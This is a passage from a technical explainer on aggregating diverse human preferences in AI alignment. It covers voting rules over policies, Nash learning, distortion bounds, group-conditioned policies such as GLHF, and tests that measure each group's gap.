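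There are infinitely many policies, so nobody can list them in order. Alamdari and colleagues represent each policy as a point that records how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies together form a solid shape, and a group's score for a policy is the share of the shape's volume that the group ranks below it. With one prompt and three responses, the shape is a triangle with a response at each corner. The scores for four policies are:

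| Policy | Share group 1 ranks below it | Share group 2 ranks below it | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Always b | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Always c | 75% | 60% | 1.35 |
| c 93% of the time, b 7% | 65% | 65% | 1.30 |

These shares stay the same if a developer multiplies a group's rewards by a positive number or adds a constant to them. Several voting and fairness rules can use them:

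- **Borda count** chooses the policy with the highest sum of shares, which here always gives c.
- **Approval voting** counts how many groups place a policy above a chosen share of all policies, such as 90 per cent.
- **Quantile fairness** makes the lowest share as high as possible, which leads to the last policy in the table.
- **The proportional veto core** lets any fraction of the voters jointly veto the same fraction of policies. If there are ten voters, for example, each can rule out a tenth of the policies.

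With any number of groups, quantile fairness can guarantee a policy that every group ranks above at least 1/*e*, or about 37 per cent, of all policies. The centre of gravity of the convex shape formed by all policies is one such policy, because any flat cut through it leaves at least that share of the volume on each side. This policy does not depend on the groups' preferences, so the algorithm searches for one that gets a higher ranking from the least satisfied group.

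The researchers tested these rules in a simulation in which an agent monitored five warehouses but could check only one at a time. The simulated people cared about different warehouses, and the researchers gave their rewards different scales. The researchers then rescaled each person's outcome to run from 0 to 1, and the table shows two measures of these rescaled outcomes. The Gini index is 0 when everyone does equally well, and the geometric mean is higher when people do well and no one does much worse than the others.

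| Rule | Gini, 5 people | Geometric mean, 5 people | Gini, 10 people | Geometric mean, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Worst-off first | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Borda count | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Quantile fairness | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

Summing the rewards gave one person almost no weight. The ranking rules did much better, but the comparison favoured them because the first two rules used the unscaled rewards, while both measures used rescaled outcomes. The researchers didn't test a sum of the rescaled rewards, which might have done nearly as well. If the larger rewards had reflected higher stakes, the apparently fairer policies would have neglected the people with the most to lose.

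Some of these rules are also hard to compute. Finding the policy that the most people rank first is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Even getting reasonably close to the best answer is hard. Approval voting has the same difficulty when people approve only policies they rank above more than seven-eighths of the others. Quantile fairness is easier to compute, but the algorithm still has to measure volumes. The researchers estimated these from 500,000 random policies in a simulation with 243 situations and six actions. They say that going beyond thousands of people, situations or actions will require better algorithms.

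Language models pose a further problem because most possible strings of text are gibberish. A random policy would produce almost nothing but gibberish, so every group would rank any sensible policy above nearly all the others. A developer would have to restrict the set of policies to make the shares informative, and the choice of restriction could affect the result.

### Nash learning as a game between policies

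Even if every group has a consistent ranking, the majority's preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three groups rank responses X, Y and Z as follows:

| Share of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | X | Y | Z |
| 30% | Y | Z | X |
| 40% | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y by 70% to 30%, Y beats Z by 60% to 40%, and Z beats X by 70% to 30%. A Bradley-Terry reward cannot match these figures, because it would have to put X 0.85 points above Y, Y 0.41 above Z, and Z 0.85 above X. The gaps around any cycle must add up to zero, but these add up to about 2.1.

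*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses a similar cycle to show that a more detailed reward model can have trade-offs. A model that doesn't distinguish two responses must give them the same score, but it also misses cycles that involve the difference between them. In tests on simulated preferences and on real ratings of jokes and sushi, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

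Nash learning from human feedback doesn't convert the comparisons into a reward. It treats training as a game in which two players each choose a policy. Each policy produces a response, and a player's payoff is the probability that a random person prefers that player's response. Nash learning looks for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

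In the example, any policy that always gives the same response loses to another. The solution gives X 20 per cent of the time, and Y and Z 40 per cent each. Against an opponent that always gives Z, this policy wins 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 50 per cent of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. It also wins 50 per cent against X and against Y, so no opponent can beat it. RLHF with a pooled reward and a very weak KL penalty would instead almost always give Z, because Z has the highest Borda score, even though 60 per cent of people prefer Y to Z.

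For a single prompt with no KL penalty, the solution is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery. Its probabilities need not match the sizes of the groups. In the example, one of the two groups of 30 per cent gets its favourite response 20 per cent of the time, and the other gets its favourite 40 per cent of the time.

A language model has too many possible responses for developers to calculate the solution directly, so they approximate it by training a policy against versions of itself. They usually add a KL penalty, as in RLHF, but apply it to both players.

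Nash learning mixes responses only when no single response beats all the others. If one does, the unpenalized policy always gives that response, even if it wins each comparison by 51 to 49.

### The price of losing intensity

Suppose 51 people prefer X to Y by 0.1 points, while 49 prefer Y to X by a full point. Choosing Y over X lowers the first group's total reward by 5.1 points and raises the second group's by 49. If people always vote for the response they prefer, X still wins by 51 votes to 49. The votes would be the same if the first group had cared ten times as much as the second.

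How consistently people choose can reveal some of this missing intensity. If people choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the first group picks X about 52 per cent of the time, and the second picks Y about 73 per cent of the time. Y then wins about 60 per cent of all comparisons. But choices reveal little about differences between very strong preferences, because people with a reward gap of 5 points and people with a gap of 50 both choose their preferred response more than 99 per cent of the time.

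Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much this can reduce average utility. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that people might get only half of what was possible. Everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person prefers *x* to *y* with probability σ(*k*(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*))), where *k* sets how reliably choices follow utilities. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

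$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

when there are many possible responses, even with unlimited data. The following example shows why. With *k* = 5, suppose 20 per cent of people value response A at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 80 per cent value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. A's average utility is 0.2, while every other response averages 0.08. Yet A wins about 50 per cent of its comparisons, as does every other response. The data therefore give no clue that A is special, and a method that picks another response delivers only 40 per cent of the possible utility.

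Without a KL penalty, Nash learning achieves this limit exactly, while Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion is at most its square:

| *k* | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Nash learning keeps its guarantee when the policy has to stay close to a reference policy. The policy it finds wins at least half its comparisons against every other policy that close to the reference, including the one with the highest average utility. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this means its average utility can't be too far below the highest.

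RLHF can do much worse under such a limit, with a distortion that grows exponentially with *k*. In Gölz and colleagues' construction, annotators mostly see a response C that the reference policy hardly ever produces. With *k* = 10, suppose 99.98 per cent of people value A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1. The remaining 0.02 per cent value only B, at 1. Both A and B nearly always lose to C, but B wins slightly more often because its few supporters strongly prefer it. If C is about 50,000 times as common in the comparison data as A or B, comparisons with C determine the rewards, and B gets a higher reward than A. The policy can't move far enough from the reference policy to produce C often, so RLHF selects B, whose average utility is about 500 times lower than A's.

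A 2026 reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, attributes this exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses that annotators compare and those that the reference policy produces. In a representative case, the distortion of a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards grows roughly in proportion to *k* times *B*, where *B* is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequencies in the two sources. If the frequencies match, the distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. The paper's plain-language summary calls the loss fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

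This weakens the argument for replacing RLHF with Nash learning to raise average utility. There should be little mismatch if annotators compare responses generated by the reference policy. A developer who reuses comparisons of another model's responses is more likely to have a large one. But neither paper's guarantee protects a minority, because a policy with high average utility can still give one group almost no utility.

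### The Sign Estimator

Aouad and colleagues also aim for high average utility. Their Sign Estimator, mentioned earlier, trains a single reward function to agree with the majority on as many comparisons as possible. It counts every wrong prediction equally, whereas the ordinary loss penalizes a wrong prediction more when the model is more confident. A count doesn't show which way to adjust the parameters, so in practice they use a smooth approximation that gets closer to the count during training.

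The method ranks responses by average utility when preferences are symmetric around the average. This is because, under that symmetry, two responses with equal average utility split the vote evenly, and a response with higher average utility than another wins a majority against it.

In their test with 200 simulated people, the researchers measured the angle between the learned preferences and the true average preferences, where zero is a perfect match. The Sign Estimator reduced the angle from 63 to 41 degrees. It also did better than sorting people into two, three or five clusters with expectation-maximization, even though it didn't use information about who made each comparison. Two clusters improved on ordinary pooled training, but three or five made the results worse again.

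These simulated people mostly agreed with one another. On a typical pair of responses, two people's chances of choosing a given response differed by about 10 percentage points. The Sign Estimator's advantage grew when the researchers exaggerated these differences. But they measured success against the average, so the test doesn't show how minorities fared.

### When a majority still wins everything

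Using rankings doesn't determine how much influence a minority gets. In the 51–49 example, if people always choose the response they prefer and there is no KL penalty, the methods give these results:

| Method | How often the policy gives X |
|---|---|
| Highest average of the true utilities | Never |
| Pooled reward, Nash learning or Sign Estimator | Always |
| Proportional veto core, with one vote per person | 51% |
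| Quantile fairness | 50% |

Under the proportional veto core, the majority can rule out any policy that gives X less than 51 per cent of the time, and the minority can rule out any policy that gives it more often. Quantile fairness gives each side its preferred response half the time, whatever their sizes. Both rules protect the minority without using any measure of how strongly people feel, so they would also protect a minority that hardly cared.

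Adding a third response can sometimes reveal that the minority strongly objects to the majority's choice. Suppose the 51 people rank X first, Y second and Z third, while the 49 rank Y first, Z second and X third. Y now has the highest Borda score, because it wins 74.5 per cent of its comparisons against the other two responses, while X wins 51 per cent. A pooled reward would therefore favour Y, but Nash learning would still always give X, which beats each alternative by 51 to 49. Borda protects the minority here only because the developer included Z, since X would have won if annotators had compared only X and Y.

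The developer still has to decide whether each group or each person gets a vote. If each group gets one vote, the result of a Borda count depends on how the developer divides people into groups, as much as an equally weighted sum does, but duplicate groups do not change the result under quantile fairness or the max-min rule. If each person gets one vote, a stable majority can win every two-way conflict under Borda, Nash learning or the Sign Estimator.

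Rankings are most useful when the size of a group's rewards mainly reflects how carefully its annotators worked or how long the reward model trained. They are a poor choice when a minority has much more at stake and the reward functions measure this reliably. A developer can check which case applies by asking some annotators how much each choice matters to them. If the learned reward gaps are larger for the choices that annotators say matter more, the rewards contain useful information that rankings would discard.

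## Giving groups different responses instead of one merged policy

Weighted sums, welfare rules and voting rules all have to settle conflicts between groups because everyone receives responses from the same policy. A group-conditioned policy avoids many of these conflicts because it can answer each group differently. But the system then has to identify who is asking, and some answers have to be the same for everyone.

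### What one shared policy cannot achieve

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, by Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, uses an example with two equally common types of user to show the limit of a shared policy. The first type values response X at 1 and response Y at 0, and the second does the reverse. Either response pleases only half the users, so a shared policy gives an average utility of one half, whatever the weights, welfare rule or voting method. A policy that can depend on each user's type can give everyone their preferred response, for an average utility of 1.

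Giving groups different responses helps less when a good compromise exists. In the earlier example with the compromise response Z, each group got about 3 points from a shared policy and would get 4 from separate responses.

Serving groups separately also removes several problems described above. A group's favourite response doesn't depend on the size of another group's rewards, so the developer needs neither a common scale nor weights between groups. Splitting a group into two identical clusters changes nobody's response, and a group that exaggerates its preferences doesn't change what the others receive. The size of a group's rewards still matters if there is a KL penalty, because it determines how far the group's policy moves from the reference policy. In the worked conflict with β = 1, for example, group B's policy gave B's preferred response only 70 per cent of the time.

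### Learning for overlapping groups

If every user belongs to exactly one group, a developer can train a separate policy for each group. But most people belong to several groups, and each person can receive only one response at a time. Treating every combination of groups as its own group could require 2<sup>K</sup> policies for *K* groups. With 20 groups, that is more than a million policies, and most combinations would have almost no data.

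Brodkey and colleagues propose an algorithm called Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), which avoids learning each combination separately. It handles one prompt with a fixed list of candidate responses. The developer names the groups in advance, and each user supplies a single comparison:

1. Each group starts with its own copy of the reference policy, called a specialist, and all the groups have equal weights.
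2. When a user arrives, the algorithm averages the specialists of that user's groups, giving more influence to those with higher weights.
3. It draws one response from this average and another at random from the remaining responses. The user picks the better one.
4. The winner gets a positive score and the loser a negative one, and surprising wins count for more. If the average gave two responses probabilities of 60 and 20 per cent, the first would earn 0.25 points for winning and the second would earn 0.75.
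5. Each of the user's groups shifts its specialist towards the winner. The group's weight rises if its specialist had favoured the winner over the loser more strongly than the average did.

The final policy averages all the policies from training, and a new user's group memberships determine which response they get. The weights come from the comparisons, although the developer still decides which groups to recognize.

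GLHF's guarantee covers all the named groups at once. With enough data, no fixed policy within the same distance of the reference policy can beat GLHF by much in comparisons judged by any group's members. This margin shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons from that group. Reaching the same margin for a group with 1 per cent of users therefore takes about 100 times as many comparisons in total as for a group that includes everyone. The number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups.

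If people choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the limit on distortion that Nash learning guarantees for the whole population also holds for each group, with distortion measured against the best fixed policy for that group. The limit falls towards 1, meaning no loss, if the group's members share a favourite response. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, no algorithm can improve on the worst-case limit.

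Guarantees for overlapping groups don't necessarily protect the whole population. Suppose three equally common kinds of user all value response A at 1 and B at 0. One group contains the first and second kinds, and another contains the second and third. A policy that gives A to the second kind and B to everyone else gives each group an average value of one half, but the population's average is only one third, because the users who receive A count towards both groups. The developer can guard against this by adding a group that includes everyone.

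### The coffee experiment

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They defined six overlapping groups: everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people with less coffee expertise, parents, and people who work from home. They trained the algorithms on one comparison per person, generated from the ratings, and measured each policy's results on people left out of training.

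In a second study, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 different personas. The table shows the average distortion for the worst-off group (lower is better).

| Method | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with all six groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with one group containing everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
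| Choosing at random | 1.12 | 1.74 |

A distortion of 1.28 means that the worst-off group got about 78 per cent of what its best fixed policy would have given it, and 1.08 means about 93 per cent. GLHF chose which pairs to compare, while Nash learning used random pairs, but this explains little of the difference, since GLHF still scored 1.09 on the coffees with random pairs.

In the coffee study, the policies trained for everyone improved the population's average but left the worst-off group worse off than a random choice would have. GLHF's advantage over a random choice was small, and a version that used random pairs did slightly worse than a random choice when the simulated choices were very noisy. Random choice did badly in the second study partly because two of the six answers were wrong.

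Both studies are small, and neither trained a language model. The researchers selected some groups because their preferences differed from the overall pattern, and they had explored the coffee data before defining those groups. The results are good evidence that conditioning on informative groups can help, but they don't show how well the information a chatbot usually has about its users would predict their preferences.

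### Reward functions that match the split in opinion

Some preference datasets don't record who made each comparison. For such data, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, developed the ensemble method mentioned earlier, in which a set of reward functions reproduces the split in people's judgments. They call an ensemble pairwise calibrated if, for every prompt *x* and pair of responses,

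$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j\,\mathbf 1\big[r_j(x,y_1)>r_j(x,y_2)\big]=p^*(x,y_1,y_2)$$

Here α<sub>j</sub> is the weight of reward function *r*<sub>j</sub>, the bracketed term is 1 if *r*<sub>j</sub> scores *y*₁ higher and 0 otherwise, and *p*\* is the share of people who prefer *y*₁.

A fairly small ensemble can closely predict the share of people who prefer each response. If a developer could copy the reward functions of *k* randomly chosen people, the squared error in the predicted share would average at most 1/(4*k*), so 25 functions would typically come within 10 percentage points. But developers can't observe people's reward functions directly. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard even for one prompt, so they build an approximate one step by step. They fit the first reward function to the share of people who chose each response,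 and each later function to the remaining error. After adding each function, they readjust all the weights to minimize the total error.

The data therefore set the weights, so, as with a pooled reward, groups that supply more of the judgments have more influence.

On four datasets, ensembles of two to four reward functions usually matched held-out votes better than the best possible single function that always backs one response. This standard is fairly easy to beat, because when people split 70 to 30, such a function has a squared error of at least 0.09 however well it is trained. The researchers also tested the reward functions by using them to rank sampled responses, but did not train a separate policy on each.

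Different populations can produce the same pairwise votes, and the best response may differ between them. Suppose people split evenly on every pair of the responses X, Y and Z. Half might rank them X, Y, Z and the other half Z, Y, X, in which case Y is nobody's favourite. Or half might rank them Y, X, Z and the other half Z, X, Y, in which case X is nobody's favourite. To tell these populations apart, a developer would have to ask people to compare three or more responses at once, either by ranking them or by choosing the best.

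An ensemble can also contain a function with extreme preferences. Halpern and colleagues show that a developer can remove functions that disagree with people far more often than the best single function does, and that doing so causes a limited loss of calibration. This could keep out harmful views, but it could also remove the only function that represents a small group.

They describe three ways to use the resulting policies. A system can show the user several responses or combine them into a consensus, pick the policy that best fits the user's stated preferences, or select a policy at random with probability proportional to its weight. Shapira and colleagues also suggest random selection and showing several responses. Random selection preserves variety, but it doesn't depend on who is asking, so it amounts to one shared policy. In the two-type example, it still gives an average of one half.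 Showing both X and Y would let every user find their favourite, but users would have more to read.

### Mixing trained models for each user

Another approach trains one policy for each reward and mixes the policies afterwards. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, object that choosing trade-offs before training gives engineers the responsibility and makes the process less transparent. Their method trains several copies of the same starting model, each on a different reward, and then averages the copies' parameters, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour:

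$$\theta=\sum_i\lambda_i\,\theta_i$$

Here θ<sub>i</sub> are the parameters of the copy trained on reward *i*, and λ<sub>i</sub> is its weight. The weights add up to one, and a developer can change them without further training. In the method as described, the developer tries many sets of weights and keeps the one that scores best on the user's own reward.

Averaging the parameters of models trained from scratch usually ruins them, but it can work for copies that start from the same trained model and stay close to it. The researchers hypothesized that the averaged model's score on each reward would be at least the average of the copies' scores. If two copies score 1.0 and 0.2 on a reward, an equal mixture should score at least 0.6. Their experiments generally supported this. On one summarization task, the mixtures did slightly worse overall than models retrained for each set of weights, and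 on another they did slightly better. The rewards in these tests mostly measured different aspects of quality, so the results don't show how well the method handles directly opposed groups.

In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained six models on conflicting preferences, two for each of three choices: simple or expert language, short or detailed answers, and a friendly or unfriendly style. Users choose one option from each pair, and the system averages the parameters of the three matching models. With ten such choices, this method would require 20 models, while training a separate model for every combination would require 1,024.

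In the researchers' human evaluation, the mixtures beat ordinary RLHF in 55 per cent of comparisons, excluding ties, but a single model trained to follow preferences stated in its prompt beat the mixtures in 56 per cent. The mixtures narrowly won when GPT-4 was the judge. Ordinary RLHF did best when GPT-4 judged general helpfulness without considering the stated preferences. The models date from 2023, and current ones follow instructions much better, so a written request may now be enough for many preferences about style, but perhaps not for values and viewpoints. Halpern and colleagues cite evidence that models told to adopt a group's perspective often give inconsistent or stereotyped responses.

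*MPO*, described earlier, mixes the models' output probabilities instead of their parameters, using weights that the developer sets or calculates. Wang and colleagues tested it as a single policy for everyone, but the same formula allows different weights for different users. With β = 0.5, the mixed policy beat the starting model in 53 per cent of comparisons on the goal where it did worst, compared with 50 per cent for equal parameter averaging and 46 per cent for max-min RLHF. With β = 0.1, all three methods did worse than the starting model on at least one goal. Mixing outputs requires keeping every model in memory, whereas averaging parameters produces one model of the usual size.

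A weight that users set for their own answers needs less justification than one that a developer sets for everybody, because the people who choose it also receive the answers it produces. However, users can only choose among the models that the developer decided to train.

### Knowing who is asking

In the two-type example, a system that identifies users' types correctly 80 per cent of the time raises average utility from 0.5 to 0.8. But if it always misidentifies the same 20 per cent of users, they never get their preferred response, which a coin toss would have given them half the time. Choosing responses by inferred group can therefore raise average utility while making some people worse off.

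Wang and colleagues at Apple found that group-specific normalization lost its advantage when they assigned users to groups at random. In another film-recommendation test, their method raised overall accuracy from 71.9 to 75.7 per cent and narrowed the accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served clusters from 12.5 to 11.3 percentage points. Another personalization method reached almost the same overall accuracy, 75.3 per cent, but widened the gap to 23.2 points.

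Developers can let people state their preferences, as Jang and colleagues do, which gives people control over what they reveal. Wang and colleagues recommend that users be able to see their assigned group, change it, or opt out of personalization. A user who reveals nothing still needs a reasonable default. GLHF can provide one if the developer includes a group containing everyone, because a user who belongs to no other group receives that group's policy.

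Privacy is harder to protect when the system infers users' groups from their past behaviour, especially if those groups reflect religion, health or politics. Wang and colleagues suggest training without collecting preference data in one place, or adding noise that hides individual contributions. The noise would probably obscure small groups' preferences most, because they have fewer comparisons to average it out. Grouping users by the style or level of detail they request may achieve much of the benefit while revealing less about them.

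### Answers that people have to share

Groups can't get different responses when the output is a single public statement, and an anonymous user may give the system no information about which group they belong to. To handle unknown user types, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, train a model for each type and then combine the models into one policy. Their min-max regret rule makes the largest regret of any group as small as possible, where a group's regret is the difference between what its best policy would give it and what it actually gets.

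Min-max regret can select a different response from the max-min rule. In the earlier example, response A gave the two groups rewards of 10 and 1, B gave them 6 and 3.5, and C gave them 4 and 4. Max-min chose C, which gives the first group 6 points less than its favourite. A gives the second group only 3 points less than its favourite, so min-max regret selects A. Adding a constant to one group's rewards doesn't change its regret, but multiplying them by one does, so the developer still needs a common unit.

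Even when separate answers are possible, giving people what they prefer may mean telling them what they want to hear. Wang and colleagues warn that personalization could increase polarization and help bad actors target misinformation. In the earlier example of two groups that disagree about whether a herbal remedy works, a group-conditioned policy could give each group an answer that confirms its belief.

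Halpern and colleagues argue that using a few policies carries less risk of echo chambers than tailoring a model to each person. Having fewer policies limits how finely a system can divide people, but a user who always receives the same matching policy may still see only one viewpoint. Showing each user several responses addresses this problem more directly. For highly contested questions, Halpern and colleagues say a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer, though they acknowledge that supposedly neutral wording can be biased and that frequent refusals make a system less useful.

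Some responses also affect people who never see them. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, 90 per cent of people slightly preferred a response that the other 10 per cent found offensive. A group-conditioned policy could show that response only to the 90 per cent, which would satisfy everyone who received it. The minority might still object to a widely used system giving other people responses that insult them. The objection is stronger when the response is advice that helps one user harm another.

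Wang and colleagues suggest keeping behaviour consistent for factual information and safety-critical uses. A developer can do this by setting common rules and letting responses vary only within them. One user might get a short explanation and another a detailed one, but both would get the same facts and safeguards. If groups also disagree about the common rules, the developer still needs weights, a welfare rule or a vote to settle them.

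## Testing whom the combined reward serves

A rule that looks fair on paper can still produce a model that leaves one group worse off than before training. Finding out means measuring what each group gets from the finished policy, and checking which of the developer's choices led to that result. A developer, or an outside reviewer with access to the models, can proceed as follows:

1. Recruit members of every group and keep some of their comparisons out of training.
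2. Train a policy for each group alone, and measure how far the combined policy falls short of it for that group.
3. Change the scales, the group boundaries and the weights, and record how often the chosen response changes.
4. Ask members of each group to compare the combined policy's responses with those of the reference policy and of their group's own policy, without telling them which is which.
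5. Publish each group's results together with the choices behind them.

### Each group's gap

Chakraborty and colleagues define an alignment gap for each group *u*. They use it for policies trained on a pooled reward, but it works for any policy π:

$$\mathrm{Gap}_u(\pi)=F_u(\pi_u^*)-F_u(\pi),\qquad F_u(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

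*F*<sub>u</sub> is the policy's average reward according to group *u*, minus the KL penalty, and π<sub>u</sub>\* is the policy that maximizes it. If π<sub>u</sub>\* is the exact optimum, the group's reward equals β ln(π<sub>u</sub>\*/π<sub>ref</sub>) plus a constant for each prompt. Substituting this into the formula gives a simpler one:

$$\mathrm{Gap}_u(\pi)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_u^*)$$

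The developer can estimate this by sampling responses from the combined policy and comparing how probable each one is under the two policies.

In the worked conflict, group A preferred response X 95 per cent of the time and group B preferred response Y 70 per cent of the time. With β = 1 and an even reference policy, the gaps are:

| Policy | How often it gives X | A's gap | B's gap | Average gap |
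|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| Weighted sum, 0.25 on A | 53% | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| Weighted sum, 0.50 on A | 74% | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

Training with equal weights reduces the average gap from 0.46 to 0.33, but it increases B's gap nearly fivefold and leaves B's members worse off than they were with the untrained model. A developer who looked only at the average would report an improvement.

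Like regret, the gap depends on the unit of each group's rewards. The table therefore can't show whether B's 0.41 is a bigger loss than A's 0.24, and the average column counts a point the same for both groups. Comparing each group's gap with its own gap under the reference policy requires no common unit.

The experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues show a similar pattern. When the ratio of majority to minority users in the training data rose from 2:1 to 6:1, the average win rate for one pair of groups rose only from 52.2 to 52.4 per cent, while the majority's rate rose from 55.6 to 58.1 per cent and the minority's fell from 48.9 to 46.7. With only 50 test prompts, these changes could easily be noise, but the average would also have hidden a real loss for the minority.

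The difference between the best-served and worst-served groups can be misleading too. In the simulation by Gopinadh and colleagues, ordinary RLHF was 56.2 per cent accurate for one group and 40 to 41 per cent accurate for the other two. Learning separate reward functions reduced the difference between best and worst from 15.9 to 9.6 points, but the group that had been served best gained only 7.3 points and ended up last, at 63.5 per cent. The gains for all three groups are a better defence of the method than the smaller difference.

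Even when groups get equal amounts of training and all of them improve, the gap between them can grow. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) describes models trained to match particular groups' answers, with the same training questions for each group. Every group's results improved, but the gap between the best-served and worst-served widened. Among political groups, it roughly doubled, because Democrats started ahead and gained more.

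### Four sensitivity tests

The gap shows who loses but not whether an arbitrary choice caused the loss. To find out, the developer can collect responses to several hundred prompts from the reference policy, the combined policy and each group's own policy. After scoring every response once with each group's reward function, the developer can recalculate the winner under different settings without retraining.

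| Test | What a change in the chosen response reveals |
|---|---|
| Double one group's rewards | The result depends on the assumption that the groups' points are worth the same. |
| Add a constant to one group's rewards | The result depends on where that group's zero is. A weighted sum should never change, so a change there means a programming error. |
| Split one group in two | The group's influence depends on how finely the developer divided people. |
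| Vary the weights across a plausible range | The weights decide the dispute, so the developer needs a reason for them. |

The doubling should come after any normalization. Z-scores and range scaling cancel a doubling applied before them, so the result would pass without testing the assumption that every group cares equally strongly.

One test is to split a group in half and give both halves the same reward function, which checks only how the combining rule counts groups. With equal weights, this split leads to the same choice of response as doubling the group's rewards. Weighting groups by size removes the effect of splitting, but doubling a group's rewards can still change the choice. Another test is to divide the group's annotators at random and fit a new reward function to each half. If this changes the choice under the max-min rule, errors in the reward functions may be determining which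 group appears worst off.

The range of weights should include every value that someone could reasonably defend. If group A contains 20 per cent of the population, for example, the range might run from 0.2, its population share, to 0.5, its weight if all groups count equally. In the worked conflict, the preferred response changes at 0.22, so these two weights favour different groups.

For each test, the developer should record how many prompts it affects and which groups gain. If doubling a group's rewards changes the choice on 2 per cent of prompts, the unit hardly matters, but a change on 40 per cent would be a serious problem. Retraining the policy with the altered setting is then worthwhile. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) argues that optimizing a flawed reward can make a policy jump abruptly from one kind of behaviour to another.

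A result can pass all four tests and still be bad for a group. With equal weights in the worked conflict, A's preferred response still wins after B's rewards are doubled, 2.94 points to 1.69. It also wins after adding a constant, splitting B in two, or varying A's weight between 0.4 and 0.6. B loses in every case, so the developer has to defend that outcome as a deliberate choice.

### Why reward-model accuracy is not enough

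Developers often test a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons. When each group has its own learned reward function, this test comes before the functions are combined, which is the step that causes the conflict. Even if both functions were perfectly accurate, the combined policy could still favor one group almost entirely.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how much rewards differ. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily slowly if it gives the policy's typical responses almost identical scores. In a weighted sum, a group with such a reward function would also have little influence, even if the function were perfectly accurate.

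Training can magnify small errors in the rewards. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a learned reward as a mixture of how acceptable a response really is, *q*, and an irrelevant feature that the preference data happened to reward, *s*:

$$r=\alpha q+(1-\alpha)s$$

Suppose α is 0.8, so that most of the reward's weight is on acceptability. One response is acceptable to 80 per cent of a group and lacks the irrelevant feature (*s* = 0), while another is acceptable to 60 per cent and has it (*s* = 1). Their rewards are 0.64 and 0.68. If the reference policy makes them equally likely, the trained policy gives the worse response 51 per cent of the time with a KL penalty of β = 1, but 98 per cent of the time with β = 0.01. At β = 0.01, average acceptance falls from 70 per cent before training to about 60 per cent.

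Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, are more optimistic about testing the reward model. They train a single reward model under fairness constraints, one of which limits how much the average probability it gives to people's preferred responses can differ between demographic groups. They prove that fairness in the reward carries over to the policy, making it fairer than one trained without the constraint. In a test on census data about employment, this constraint reduced the difference between groups from 0.037 to 0.007 without lowering accuracy.

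This is a good reason to correct unfairness in the reward model early, but equal treatment in this sense doesn't mean the groups are well served. A model that predicts every group's choices only slightly better than a coin toss would also satisfy the constraint.

Reward-model tests are more useful when researchers have checked them against the policies that the reward models produce. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) makes this check for individual preferences, using the reward models both to select the best of several responses and to train policies by reinforcement learning. Its scores predicted the quality of the resulting policies better than other benchmarks did. A developer can use such a benchmark to reject poor reward models before training policies on them, then test the policies trained on the rest.

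### Simulated annotators, surveys and real ratings

Simulated annotators are a cheap way to check whether an algorithm works, but they are weak evidence about real people. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 both to simulate the annotators and to judge the trained models, so their win rates measure how well the models satisfied GPT-4's simulation of each group's preferences.

Survey answers come from real people and often cover many countries. Srewa and colleagues used a collection of 2,554 questions, but it had each country's answers to only some of them, so they used a model's predictions as targets. Even complete survey data would differ from preferences over responses. Someone who opposes immigration might still want a chatbot to explain both sides fairly, and a model that matched their survey answer would serve them badly.

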